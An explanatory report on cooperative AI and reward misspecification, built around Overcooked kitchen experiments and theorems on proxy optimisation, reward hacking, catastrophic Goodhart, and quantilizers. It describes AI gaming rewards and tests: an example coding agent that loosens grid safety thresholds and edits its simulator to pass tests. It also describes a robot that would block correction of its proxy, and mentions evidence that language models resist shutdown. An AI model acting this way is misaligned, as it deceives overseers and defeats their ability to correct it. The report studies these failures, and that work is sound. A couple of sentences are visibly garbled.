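# Cooperative AI and users whose objectives differ from the reward the designer specified

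## The stated reward, the intended objective and the user's objective

Cooperative AI is a branch of AI research on systems that work with other agents, including people. Many of these systems are trained by reinforcement learning. A designer specifies a reward, which is a number that scores the system's behaviour, and training adjusts that behaviour to maximise the reward. The person who later works with the system has their own objectives, which the reward may not reflect.

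For example, Carroll, Shah and colleagues wrote a simplified version of the commercial game Overcooked for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks share a kitchen laid out on a grid and cannot speak to each other. At each time step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with the tile in front, such as by taking an onion from a dispenser or dropping it in a pot. Once a pot holds three onions, the soup cooks for 20 time steps. When one of the cooks puts the soup in a dish and carries it to the serving area, both receive 20 points.

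*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) added tomatoes as an ingredient. In one of its kitchens, Distant Tomato, the orders are for a soup of three onions and a soup of three tomatoes, and either earns 20 points. Tomato soup cooks in 10 time steps and onion soup in 20, but fetching tomatoes takes so much walking that onion soup still earns points faster. A soup that mixes the two ingredients earns no points.

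Yu and colleagues put an agent in this kitchen that had been trained with an existing method, fictitious co-play. This method first trains a pool of artificial partners on the game's score, then trains a final agent to play well with all of them. All the partners in the pool had settled on onion soup, so the final agent never worked with a tomato cook and learned to fetch only onions. When a person who dislikes onions starts filling a pot with tomatoes, this agent adds an onion. The pot starts cooking automatically once it holds three items, so two tomatoes and an onion become a soup worth no points. This spoils the person's plan and also lowers the agent's own score.

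### States, rewards and best responses

A few terms from reinforcement learning make the case easier to take apart. A *state* describes the whole situation at one moment: where the cooks stand, what they carry, what each pot holds, how much time remains. An *action* is one of the six moves. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly with some randomness. The *reward* is the number the game pays at each step, which in the kitchen is 0 nearly all of the time and 20 when a soup goes out. Training aims at more than the next reward. It aims at the *discounted return*, the expected sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

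$$J(\pi_A, \pi_H) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \, R(s_t, a_t^A, a_t^H)\right]$$

The agent follows policy $\pi_A$ and the person follows policy $\pi_H$. The state at step $t$ is $s_t$, the two $a_t$ terms are their actions, and $R$ is the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a 20-point soup served 100 steps from now adds about 7 points to the return.

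A *best response* is the policy that earns the highest return when the other party's policy stays fixed. It depends on both the partner and the reward $R$ used to compute the return. If $R$ is the game's score and the partner only cooks tomatoes, the best response is to help with the tomatoes, or at least to keep onions out of the pot. The onion agent had learned something close to a best response to a pool of onion cooks, but was then paired with a partner who cooked differently.

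*Self-play* means training an agent with copies of itself as partners. It has produced agents that beat human experts at Go and other competitive games, but Carroll and colleagues use two small decision trees to explain why that success need not carry over to teamwork. In the competitive tree, the machine plans for a perfect opponent and expects 3 points, but the human makes a mistake and the machine gets 7. In the cooperative tree, it aims for the 8 points it would get with a perfect partner, but the human makes a mistake and the team gets 1, the lowest score on the tree. A teammate's mistake, unlike an opponent's, lowers the score for both, and lowers it further if the agent's policy made no allowance for it. The tomato cook adds a difficulty unrelated to mistakes, because copies trained on one score may differ in their routes and skill but all have the same objective.

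### Three kinds of divergence

The *stated reward* is the number the agent trains on, 20 points per soup. The *intended objective* is what the designer meant that number to capture, perhaps a well-run kitchen. The *user's objective* is what the person cooking with the agent wants. The stated reward can differ from the intended objective, and either can differ from the user's objective. People can also fail to do what would achieve their own objectives.

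A *specification error* is a difference between the stated reward and the intended objective. Carroll and colleagues' training bonuses show how one could arise. To speed up training, they gave their self-play agents small bonuses for placing an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while a soup was cooking and putting soup in a dish, and they gradually reduced the bonuses to zero. If the dish bonus had stayed in place, an agent could have kept collecting it by repeatedly picking up a dish and putting it down while the soup cooked. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) recall a textbook case with the same structure, in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. These errors would exist even if the user and designer wanted exactly the same thing.

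A *preference difference* is a difference between the intended objective and the user's objective. It can arise without anyone making a mistake. For example, the designer may have intended exactly what the score rewards, as many soups as possible, while the user dislikes onions. Ghosh, Mahdavi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships*, give the example of a self-driving car whose user prefers scenic routes to the fastest one.

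A *behavioural error* is a difference between what a person does and what would best serve that person's own objective. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a person standing near the dishes and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. The team does best if the person fetches the onion and the agent delivers the soup. The person wants the same points as the agent but seems about to pick up a dish instead. An agent whose policy assumes a perfect partner also goes for a dish, and nobody fills the pot.

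Suppose the agent sees the person walk to the far dispenser and pick up a tomato. This act alone doesn't show which objective the person is pursuing. The person may like tomato soup. Or they may want the highest score and know that tomato soup cooks in half the time, but have not accounted for the walk. Or the diners may have been asking for tomato soup all evening, and the designer may have meant the cooks to please the diners, even though the score gives 20 points for either soup. In that case, the person is pursuing the intended objective more faithfully than the agent is.

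The right response for the next few steps is also much the same, since adding an onion to a pot of tomatoes helps nobody. The right response for the next pot depends on the case. If the person prefers tomatoes, the agent should fetch tomatoes and accept a lower score. If the person has misjudged the walk, fetching tomatoes compounds the error, and the agent would help more by starting an onion soup and leaving an onion within reach. If the reward itself is wrong, the designer has to change it, because the agent can't fix it by attending to this partner. Until then, an agent that is very good at scoring points does more harm than a clumsy one.

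Telling the person how long the walk takes can separate two of these cases. Someone who had misjudged it will switch to onions, and someone who likes tomatoes will not. Watching the person play is a weaker test. Yu and colleagues, who study "zero-shot" cooperation with partners the agent has never met, prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward function makes it an equilibrium strategy, meaning that a partner with that reward could do no better by playing otherwise. A cook who keeps walking into the counter could be a bad player, or a good player with a reward for walking into counters. The result is useful for generating varied training partners, but it doesn't help distinguish a preference from a mistake, and Yu and colleagues call both "biased". *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) uses separate unknown parameters for what the person values and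 for the person's biases. Separating them is better because an assistant that treats mistakes as preferences will help people do things they would rather not have done.

### Two meanings of "cooperative AI"

The phrase "cooperative AI" has a broad use and a narrow one. In the broad use, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues define the field in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) as AI research that tries to help individuals, humans and machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. Their programme ranges from self-driving cars that negotiate a merge to software that helps states share pandemic data, and they sort the necessary capabilities into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. GovAI, the governance research centre where Dafoe worked, says on its page on the paper that it led to the creation of a $15 million foundation.

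In its narrow use, "cooperative AI" means the study of human-AI teamwork, usually one person and one machine on a shared task, including the kitchen experiments. Dafoe and colleagues would place much of this work at the edge of their field. They distinguish "vertical" coordination, where a machine ought to do what its human principal intends, from "horizontal" coordination among several principals whose preferences all count. Alignment, making the machine's preferences what the human intends, is vertical. They leave it largely outside their programme, which takes the parties' preferences as given. Where alignment succeeds, person and machine have purely common interests, which Dafoe and colleagues consider a limiting case. A commentary in *Nature* the following year, by Dafoe and five co-authors, seems to separate alignment from cooperative AI less sharply. The University of Waterloo's *Kate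 Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021) summarises it as a call for AI with social understanding, and lists among its aims AI that "aligns fairly with human intentions, preferences and values".

The tomato cook does not fit neatly on either side of the distinction between vertical and horizontal. As specified, Overcooked is a game of pure common interest, since both cooks receive the same 20 points. Once one of them cares about tomatoes, it becomes a mixed-motive game, in which both want to serve soup but disagree about which soup. The machine has no stake of its own in that disagreement. It pursues the designer's objective, or the designer's best attempt to write it down. There are therefore two human principals, the designer and the user, and only the user is present.

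### Adapting to a person and serving a person

Although it may not be enough, closer attention to its partner would help the onion agent. When two tomatoes are already in the pot, adding a third raises the score and gives the person the soup they want, so an agent that tracks its partner will do the right thing by both measures.

Take the same kitchen with the pots empty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a game has room for ten onion soups or eight tomato soups, which makes 200 points against 160. The tomato cook sets off for the far dispenser. An agent with an excellent model of this person predicts the length of the walk and fills the pot with onions before the person returns. The person finds onion soup cooking, gives up on tomatoes and fetches a dish. The agent has adapted closely to its partner, the score is as high as it can be, and the person has spent the game making onion soup.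 (The manoeuvre depends on the person giving way. With a partner who would throw the tomato in regardless, the same agent would earn more by cooking tomatoes, which means that stubborn people get better service from it than accommodating ones.)

Whether adapting to a user is enough to serve them depends on which reward the agent maximises. In Yu and colleagues' model, the partner maximises a hidden reward function, while the agent maximises the task score. The agent has reason to work out what its partner is trying to do, since that affects the score, but a partner's liking for tomato soup does not make the soup worth more to the agent. In Ghosh and colleagues' model, the agent's reward depends on the user's "type", a hidden parameter that includes the user's preferences, so the agent's best response to a user serves that user by construction. They also prove that an agent with one fixed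 policy for all users can fall arbitrarily far short of what it could achieve if it knew the type, so some adaptation is necessary to serve people whose wants vary.

A robot can serve a person without adopting that person's tastes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches someone in the morning. It should learn that this person wants coffee, but should not start wanting coffee itself. They propose giving the robot one permanent objective, to maximise reward for the human, and letting it learn what that reward is. In the kitchen, such an agent would cook tomatoes or onions depending on what its current partner wants.

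The rest of this report therefore examines whether a system that better predicts and accommodates a person also brings about more of what that person wants when their objective differs from the reward the system maximises. Where it does not, the question is whether to change the reward, the training partners, or what the system can learn about the person while they work.

Research has come at this from two directions. In 2007 Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, described an assistant that observes a person pursuing a goal it cannot see. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) named the model the hidden-goal Markov decision process, and in the journal version Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) suggest as one possible goal the dish that the person would like to cook, with all rewards counted from the person's side. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (2016)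 turned the person from a part of the environment into a second player, who has reason to teach the robot what the shared reward is. The other direction starts from a task with a known score. Overcooked became a test bed for it in 2019, and the hidden-utility training of Yu and colleagues (2023) put partners with other aims into the agent's practice games. Both lines are still active. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a paper on *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026)

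One paper studies a robot that must infer from its partner's moves which shape the partner wants to build with blocks. *CooT* (2025) instructed participants playing Overcooked to serve as many orders as they could. This gave them the designer's objective and left little room for a different goal, such as cooking with tomatoes.

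## What happens when a system maximises an incomplete reward

The simplest specification error is an omission. The kitchen's score counts soups, but the designer may also have cared about wasted onions, a clean floor or whether the other cook enjoyed the shift. A clumsy agent has little effect on these, but an agent that keeps getting better at raising the score may have a large effect. The usual summary is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: once people make a measure into a target, it stops being a good measure. The law doesn't specify when this happens or how bad the results are. Several groups have tried to work out both, and their answers range from outcomes no better than before to outcomes that get worse without limit, largely because they define "proxy" differently.

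### Leaving out an attribute

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of numerical attributes. The human's true utility, which is the intended objective, rises with every attribute. A resource constraint prevents all the attributes from being high at once, and each has a minimum value. The human gives the robot a proxy utility, the stated reward, that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world in small steps, within the constraint, until the proxy is as high as possible.

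For example, suppose two attributes, $a$ and $b$, share ten units of a resource, so $a + b = 10$. True utility is $\ln a + \ln b$, but the proxy includes only $a$.

| $a$ | $b$ | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 9.99 | −2.30 |

Starting from (2, 8), the robot raises true utility by moving the first three units from $b$ to $a$. After (5, 5), any further transfer lowers true utility while the proxy keeps rising. The last step in the table raises the proxy by less than one per cent and lowers true utility by 2.3. If $b$ can go arbitrarily close to zero, true utility falls without limit.

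Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers include only the first two in the proxy because they are easier to measure. As the system maximises the proxy, total utility rises, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same happens with every other pair of attributes the designers could have chosen.

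To prove that omitted attributes end up at their floors, suppose the robot has settled in a state where $b$ is still above its floor. The robot could then take a little from $b$, use the freed resource on $a$, and raise the proxy, so it had not finished maximising. The argument holds whether the designer forgot $b$ or never cared about it. If $b$ is something only the user values, such as tomato soup, a reward that captures the designer's intention perfectly is still incomplete for the user, and maximising it still drives $b$ to its floor.

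### How bad the floor is

An attribute at its floor may be no great loss. For the loss to be unlimited, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two conditions. For every level of utility $u$, the states that respect the resource constraint and are worth at least $u$ must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually reaches a state that is either impossible or worse than $u$. At least one omitted attribute must also have a low enough floor. When both conditions hold, a robot that fully optimises the incomplete proxy ends at or below $u$, however low $u$ is and whatever algorithm the robot runs. Diminishing returns are the typical reason for compactness: each further unit of resource spent on an attribute buys less utility, and eventually almost none. (The logarithms above illustrate the theorem without strictly satisfying it, because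 the theorem needs a utility defined for negative values too. The function $-e^{-a} - e^{-b}$ meets the conditions.)

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, thinks compactness is the wrong condition, and gives an example with two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. True utility is $x + y$, neither attribute can fall below zero, and the constraint is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Maximising a proxy that counts only happiness leads to roughly (4.25, 0), which is worth 4.25. This does harm if the world started at (3, 3), worth 6, but helps if it started at (2, 2), worth 4, even though it eliminates beauty. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether the optimisation helps or harms. It also excludes every utility function with a worst possible value, though Neth shows that maximising a proxy can fail in the same way for these functions.

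Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state in which it sits at its floor is worse than today. Under this condition, a robot that settles at the maximum of its proxy leaves the human worse off than if it had done nothing. The condition assumes much of the conclusion, but it gives the designer something to check, namely what the reward leaves out and whether losing all of it would be worse than having no system. The answer is probably no for a cook who mildly dislikes onions and yes for one who is allergic to them. Both versions of the argument describe where optimisation ends but not how soon harm occurs, and a system that stops well short of that end point may do only good.

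### Proxies that leave nothing out

Neth's other objection is that the 2020 model covers only "subset proxies", which leave out some attributes. A designer might instead include every attribute but get the weights wrong, or use a different quantity because it usually correlates with the one that matters. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers the case of wrong weights. It assumes that training guarantees an agent that prefers more of every attribute the humans care about, so the agent and the humans can disagree only about how to trade those attributes off.

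That guarantee helps somewhat, since the agent will end up on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. But Cross and colleagues prove that, when the feasible states are bounded, any point on the frontier can be optimal for some such agent. If humans value one of these points at $\eta$ or less, some proxy still leads to it. Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant and whose reward depends on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Under some proxy of this kind, the agent gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

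In the two-attribute example, the harm depends on the kind of mistake in the proxy. Suppose the proxy is $w \ln a + (1 - w) \ln b$, so the agent chooses $a = 10w$. If $w$ is 0.6 instead of the correct 0.5, the agent settles at (6, 4), where true utility is 3.18 against a best possible 3.22, and hardly anyone would notice the difference. If $w$ is 0.99, it settles at (9.9, 0.1), where true utility is about −0.01. Now suppose the designer gets the weights almost right but omits diminishing returns, writing $0.51a + 0.49b$. The agent then puts the whole resource into $a$, as it would if $b$ were missing from the proxy. Including every attribute therefore protects the human when the proxy also has roughly the right shape, but otherwise may not protect them at all.

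A reward can also contain too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a reward that gives credit for a step towards the goal as though the step were valuable in itself. The dish bonus from the kitchen is an example. The agent could collect the 3-point bonus ten times while one soup cooks, earning 30 points against 20 for the soup, while nobody fills the next pot. The trouble comes from an extra term that the designer valued only for what it led to, and not from anything the designer left out.

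### When a higher score can mean a worse result

It would help to know which rewards are safe to maximise at all. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. A pair of rewards is therefore hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

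"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls a pair of reward functions hackable if a change of policy can increase the expected return under one while decreasing it under the other. It proves that if the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, almost every pair is hackable. The only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies alike and pairs in which one reward is constant and so gives no guidance. With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs always exist.

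An invented example shows how allowing random policies can make an unhackable pair of rewards hackable. Three policies have proxy returns of 1, 2 and 3 and true returns of 1, 1 and 5. Switching to a policy with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return, so the pair is unhackable. If the agent can also choose at random, following the worst policy 60 per cent of the time and the best 40 per cent, this mixture has a proxy return of 1.8 and a true return of 2.6. Switching from the mixture to the middle policy raises the proxy return to 2 but lowers the true return to 1.

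The definition is very strict. A single bad comparison between two policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no training process would ever switch from one to the other. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which starts from a reference policy, such as the system's behaviour before training. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and it counts as hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to what a designer wants to know, because it compares the trained system with the one they already had.

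### Why the size of the errors matters

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask a similar question about language models in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model against a reward learned from people's comparisons of outputs. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, the model's behaviour before this training. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Developers hope that a model which stays close to its old behaviour will not produce outputs for which the learned reward is badly wrong.

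Kwa and colleagues write the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true utility and $X$ is the error. The effect of maximising $U$ depends on the tail of $X$, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, the probability of an error falls at least exponentially with its size, while in a heavy-tailed one it falls more slowly and extreme values occasionally occur.

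If the base policy's reward is heavy-tailed, a model can raise its average reward without limit while barely changing its behaviour. Suppose the base policy earns a reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. It then has a one in a hundred million chance of earning more than 10,000. A new policy that produces such outputs one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average by at least 10. Its divergence from the base policy is only about 0.01 nats, the natural-log unit. If the reward followed a standard normal distribution, the same change would produce a divergence of some 50,000 nats. In the heavy-tailed case the penalty does little to prevent the change, and the extra reward can be all error. True utility, and so the model's helpfulness to a user, then ends up no higher than under the base policy. This is what "catastrophic" means in the paper's title, and it is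 much milder than the unlimited loss in the resource model.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, true utility instead grows without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty. To see why, suppose true utility $V$ and error $X$ are both standard normal, and an output has a score $V + X$ of 10. On average, half of that score is true utility. If the errors were heavy-tailed, nearly all of a very high score would come from a single large error.

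Kwa and colleagues measured the rewards that two open-source reward models gave to thousands of token sequences, and found them consistent with light tails. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1 per cent of outputs would have required about 13 nats and raised the reward by less than 0.03. This is fairly reassuring about those models, but Kwa and colleagues say that errors seem not to be independent of true performance in practice. They give an example in which large errors occur only among outputs of middling quality. Selecting for very high scores then selects middling outputs, even though the errors have light tails and average zero. Gao and colleagues had earlier found in experiments that true performance eventually falls as models optimise harder against a learned reward, and Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence is the likely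 explanation.

### How much a safe reward would have to contain

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) tries to quantify how detailed a reward must be to avoid the risks of a simple one. It studies rewards that depend only on outcomes, which it calls consequentialist, and an agent that knows its environment well enough to maximise them. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. The designer could patch the reward against either move, but it is difficult to think of all such moves beforehand.

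Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ somewhere between two baselines. The first is the value of the best policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot with a randomly initialised network, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the value that results when a capable agent maximises a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. They expect this to be far worse, because the agent would rearrange the world to serve an arbitrary goal.

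The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment could bring about exactly that outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. Let $p$ be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If rewards are independent across outcomes, and also independent of what is attainable, then any reward whose maximisation meets the threshold must carry at least this much information about the designer's true reward:

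$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\big).$$

Here $\bar V$ is the expected value from maximising an unrelated reward, $\bar\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and $d_{\text{KL}}$ is the divergence between two biased coins with those probabilities of heads. The reasoning is that the designer cannot name just one good outcome, because it may be unattainable. The reward has to specify enough good outcomes that the agent can reach at least one. On average the agent would have to go through about $1/p$ of them.

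With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, the divergence is

$$0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.33 \text{ bits}.$$

If attainability is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. That is roughly the size of a short novel in plain text, which is too small to be an obstacle. At one in a trillion, the bound is 290 gigabytes, and at one in a million trillion, it is 290 petabytes. Reducing the baseline term has much less effect because the bound depends on it only logarithmically. Cutting it from 0.01 to one in a million increases the bound by a little less than a factor of four.

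The claim that a safe reward needs a prohibitive amount of information depends on extremely small values of $p$. Marklund and colleagues get these values by treating an outcome as the complete record of everything the coding agent will observe, including every prompt and log line. Any exact record like this is almost impossible to bring about. They suggest that specifying one might take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of them. But by their own derivation, the information needed to pick out a *safe* outcome depends on what share of outcomes are safe. If one in a thousand is safe, ten bits are enough, however long the records are. Terabytes would be necessary only if safe records were an extremely small share of all possible records.

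The assumption of independence matters even more. It means that the agent can't infer the value of one outcome from the value of another. If it learns that a kitchen fire at noon is bad, it still can't tell whether a fire at one minute past is bad. The reward is then a huge table with a separate entry for every outcome, which takes a lot of information to specify. But learning a reward from examples relies on the fact that similar outcomes usually have similar values.

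Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and extend the theorem to outcomes grouped into cells, with one reward for everything in a cell and no connection between cells. The bound then depends on a cell's attainability, meaning the chance of reaching some outcome in it. They argue that generalisation still would not help much, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case they consider, either all outcomes in a cell are attainable or none are, so the cell is no easier to reach than any one of them.

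Most of the argument seems to me to depend on this extreme case, which isn't very plausible. If a cell contains 1,000 outcomes, each independently attainable one time in a thousand, the agent can reach at least one of them about 63 per cent of the time, and the multiplier $1/p$ drops from 1,000 to about 1.6. Similarly, "The soup went out and nobody got hurt" covers a vast number of exact histories. Most of them are impossible on any given evening, but at least one is nearly always possible. How much information a safe reward needs therefore depends on how well a system generalises from one situation to another, which the theorem doesn't settle.

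### From a possible failure to a likely one

Cross and colleagues also present a model without attributes, in which researchers test how far an agent's values agree with their own. The researchers and the agent each assign every state of the world a value from 0 to 1. The researchers deploy the agent if it disagrees with them on at most a fraction $\beta$ of the states. In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains arrive. Each switch can send its train straight on or make it turn, and the trains crash if both turn.

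| Switches | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three states out of four, so it passes any test with $\beta$ of at least a quarter, but it then crashes the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that if humans regard no state as perfect, a test that tolerates even one wrong value will pass some catastrophic agent. With 20 switches there are over a million states, and researchers would have to rule out an error on every one. In a continuous version of the model, no test of this kind is strict enough, because a catastrophic value function can match the human one everywhere except in a very thin spike at the worst state.

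These results show only that such cases exist, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. They call the function with the spike "not particularly natural" and expect that most natural proxies that pass a strict test would be well aligned. Estimating how likely a catastrophe is would require knowing how likely training is to produce each value function, which their model does not cover.

For a crude estimate of how likely a crash is, suppose training gets exactly one of the four railway values wrong, each with equal chance, and replaces it with a random number between 0 and 1. The agent crashes the trains only if the wrong value is the one for the crash and the random number exceeds 0.9, which has a one in forty chance. The agent picks one of the slower routes in about nine cases out of forty and does exactly what the humans wanted in the other thirty.

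With 20 switches, however, a test that tolerates errors on 1 per cent of the states may allow over 10,000 wrong values. At least one of them will almost certainly be higher than every correct value, and a strong optimiser will go to the state with the highest value. If the errors are unrelated to how good a state really is, the agent ends up in a typical state, not necessarily the worst one, much as heavy-tailed errors leave a language model no better than its base policy. That is a disaster if most settings of the switches cause a crash somewhere.

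Marklund and colleagues' theorem is stronger than an existence result because it concerns expected performance. When a reward carries too little information, the agent falls below the threshold on average over the rewards and environments the model allows. But this average again depends on independence, and developers don't draw rewards at random in real training. They test where they expect trouble, and a railway engineer would check for crashes first. Such testing may catch the railway agent's failure, but it is less useful against failures nobody has thought of.

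### From the wrong reward to seeking power

People who argue that AI poses a catastrophic risk often add that an agent with the wrong objective will try to gain resources and avoid being switched off, because both are useful for almost any objective. None of the theorems above includes this claim. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot redistributes a resource it already controls. The railway agent throws two switches that the humans put in its charge. So a proof that an incomplete reward leads to harm is not by itself a reason to expect an agent to seek power.

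That conclusion needs further premises, each of which can be false. First, the agent has to choose its actions by their consequences. Marklund and colleagues point out that many systems finish training early and then run with fixed parameters, so they are not explicitly optimising an outcome-based objective once people use them. They leave for future work whether such systems nevertheless act as if they were. Neth notes that it is controversial to model AI systems as utility maximisers. Marklund and colleagues also cite Turner and colleagues (2021) on why optimal policies tend to seek power, but a trained policy need not be optimal. Second, the agent needs some way of gaining power, which a cook with six possible moves does not have. Third, the reward has to come soon enough to justify the effort. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004 per cent of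 its value, so a long campaign to acquire resources would rarely be worthwhile.

Still, the worry about power-seeking has a clear basis at (5, 5) in the 2020 model, where the human would like to replace the proxy with one that also counts $b$. A robot that is rewarded only for $a$, and can foresee the change, would get more $a$ by preventing it. The model rules this out by assuming that the robot optimises whatever proxy it has at the time, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that someone would have to make sure a real robot does not interfere. The case against expecting power-seeking is therefore strongest for systems with narrow tasks and short horizons, and it weakens as systems plan further ahead and become more capable. Neth mentions some evidence that language models resist shutdown, but thinks it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

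### Changing the reward or limiting the optimisation

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that several remedies work in their model. If the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility, but this requires the robot to avoid affecting things nobody has told it about. The human can also keep revising the proxy. If the robot may waste resources, the human's only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If the robot never lowers an omitted attribute except to raise one in the proxy, the human can name the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource, let the robot improve them for a short while, and then choose again. Starting from (2, 8), the human would include $a$ in the proxy until the two attributes are equal. The two remedies combined converge on the best possible state when the proxy always contains the most and the least valuable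 attributes at the margin and the robot holds the rest constant.

Neth replies that a human who could do this would hardly need a proxy. It requires measuring every attribute and how much each matters at every moment, and people use proxies precisely because they cannot measure those things. This objection seems right about the guarantee of reaching the best state. It is weaker against the general idea of revising a reward when something goes wrong, which Neth accepts can sometimes avoid failure.

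The other group of remedies leaves the reward as it is and limits how hard the system pursues it. Staying close to a base policy is the most common in practice. Marklund and colleagues prove a result in its favour, which they call Goldilocks' law. Let $P_0$ be a random choice among the best uninformed policies. The agent picks a distribution over policies $P$ that maximises

$$\lambda \, \mathbb{E}_P[\text{proxy reward}] - d_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0),$$

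where a larger $\lambda$ means harder optimisation. However few bits of information the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some $\lambda$ above zero with which the agent does better than it would without any information. The only requirement is that some of the uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. This is encouraging, but it is again only a proof of existence. It gives no way to find the right $\lambda$, and the improvement may be tiny. Kwa and colleagues' result is a further warning, since with heavy-tailed errors a small divergence is compatible with a policy that earns a huge reward and does no good.

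A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 and Cross and colleagues recommend, chooses at random among the top fraction $q$ of actions, ranked by the proxy. Any particular action is then at most $1/q$ times as likely as it would be if the choice were random among all actions. Suppose an agent with 20 on-off switches correctly values every combination except one, which causes a crash but which it ranks first. A maximiser always picks the crash, whereas a quantilizer with $q$ at 1 per cent picks it about once in 10,000 times. The drawback is that the quantilizer usually picks a good combination when a better one was available.

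The protection depends on how rare the errors are. At the small junction with $q$ at one half, the agent chooses the crash or the best route with equal probability. The expected human value is 0.45, above the maximiser's zero but below the 0.5 from setting the switches at random. If a tenth of all actions are harmful and the proxy ranks them highest, choosing from the top 1 per cent gives no protection.

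With early stopping, the designer lets the system improve its score for a while and halts it before the score and the true objective diverge. Neth calls a version of this "chill optimization", in which the designer continues while things are getting better, stops when they get worse, and then looks for a better proxy. This doesn't require measuring every attribute, but someone has to know whether true utility is rising or falling. That can be hard to tell when the damage comes late, or when something else is making things worse at the same time. A designer who watches only the score sees $a$ climb from 5 to 9.9 and has no reason to stop. A person working alongside the system may notice the missing $b$ much earlier if they care about it, but to act on this they need some way to halt the agent or correct its reward.

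## Training agents for partners who want something else

A designer can also keep the score and change the partners the agent trains with. Most research on Overcooked has done this. An agent that has trained with many kinds of cook may cope better with a stranger, including one who wants tomato soup. But it still tries to raise the score, even when the stranger wants something else.

### Why self-play works against opponents and fails with teammates

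In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Suppose self-play has found an equilibrium strategy that earns $v$ points on average against a perfect opponent. A perfect opponent is the worst case, so the strategy averages at least $v$ against anyone, including a human who plays in a way the agent never met in training. If the game has several equilibrium strategies, it doesn't matter which one the agent has learned, because they all carry the same guarantee.

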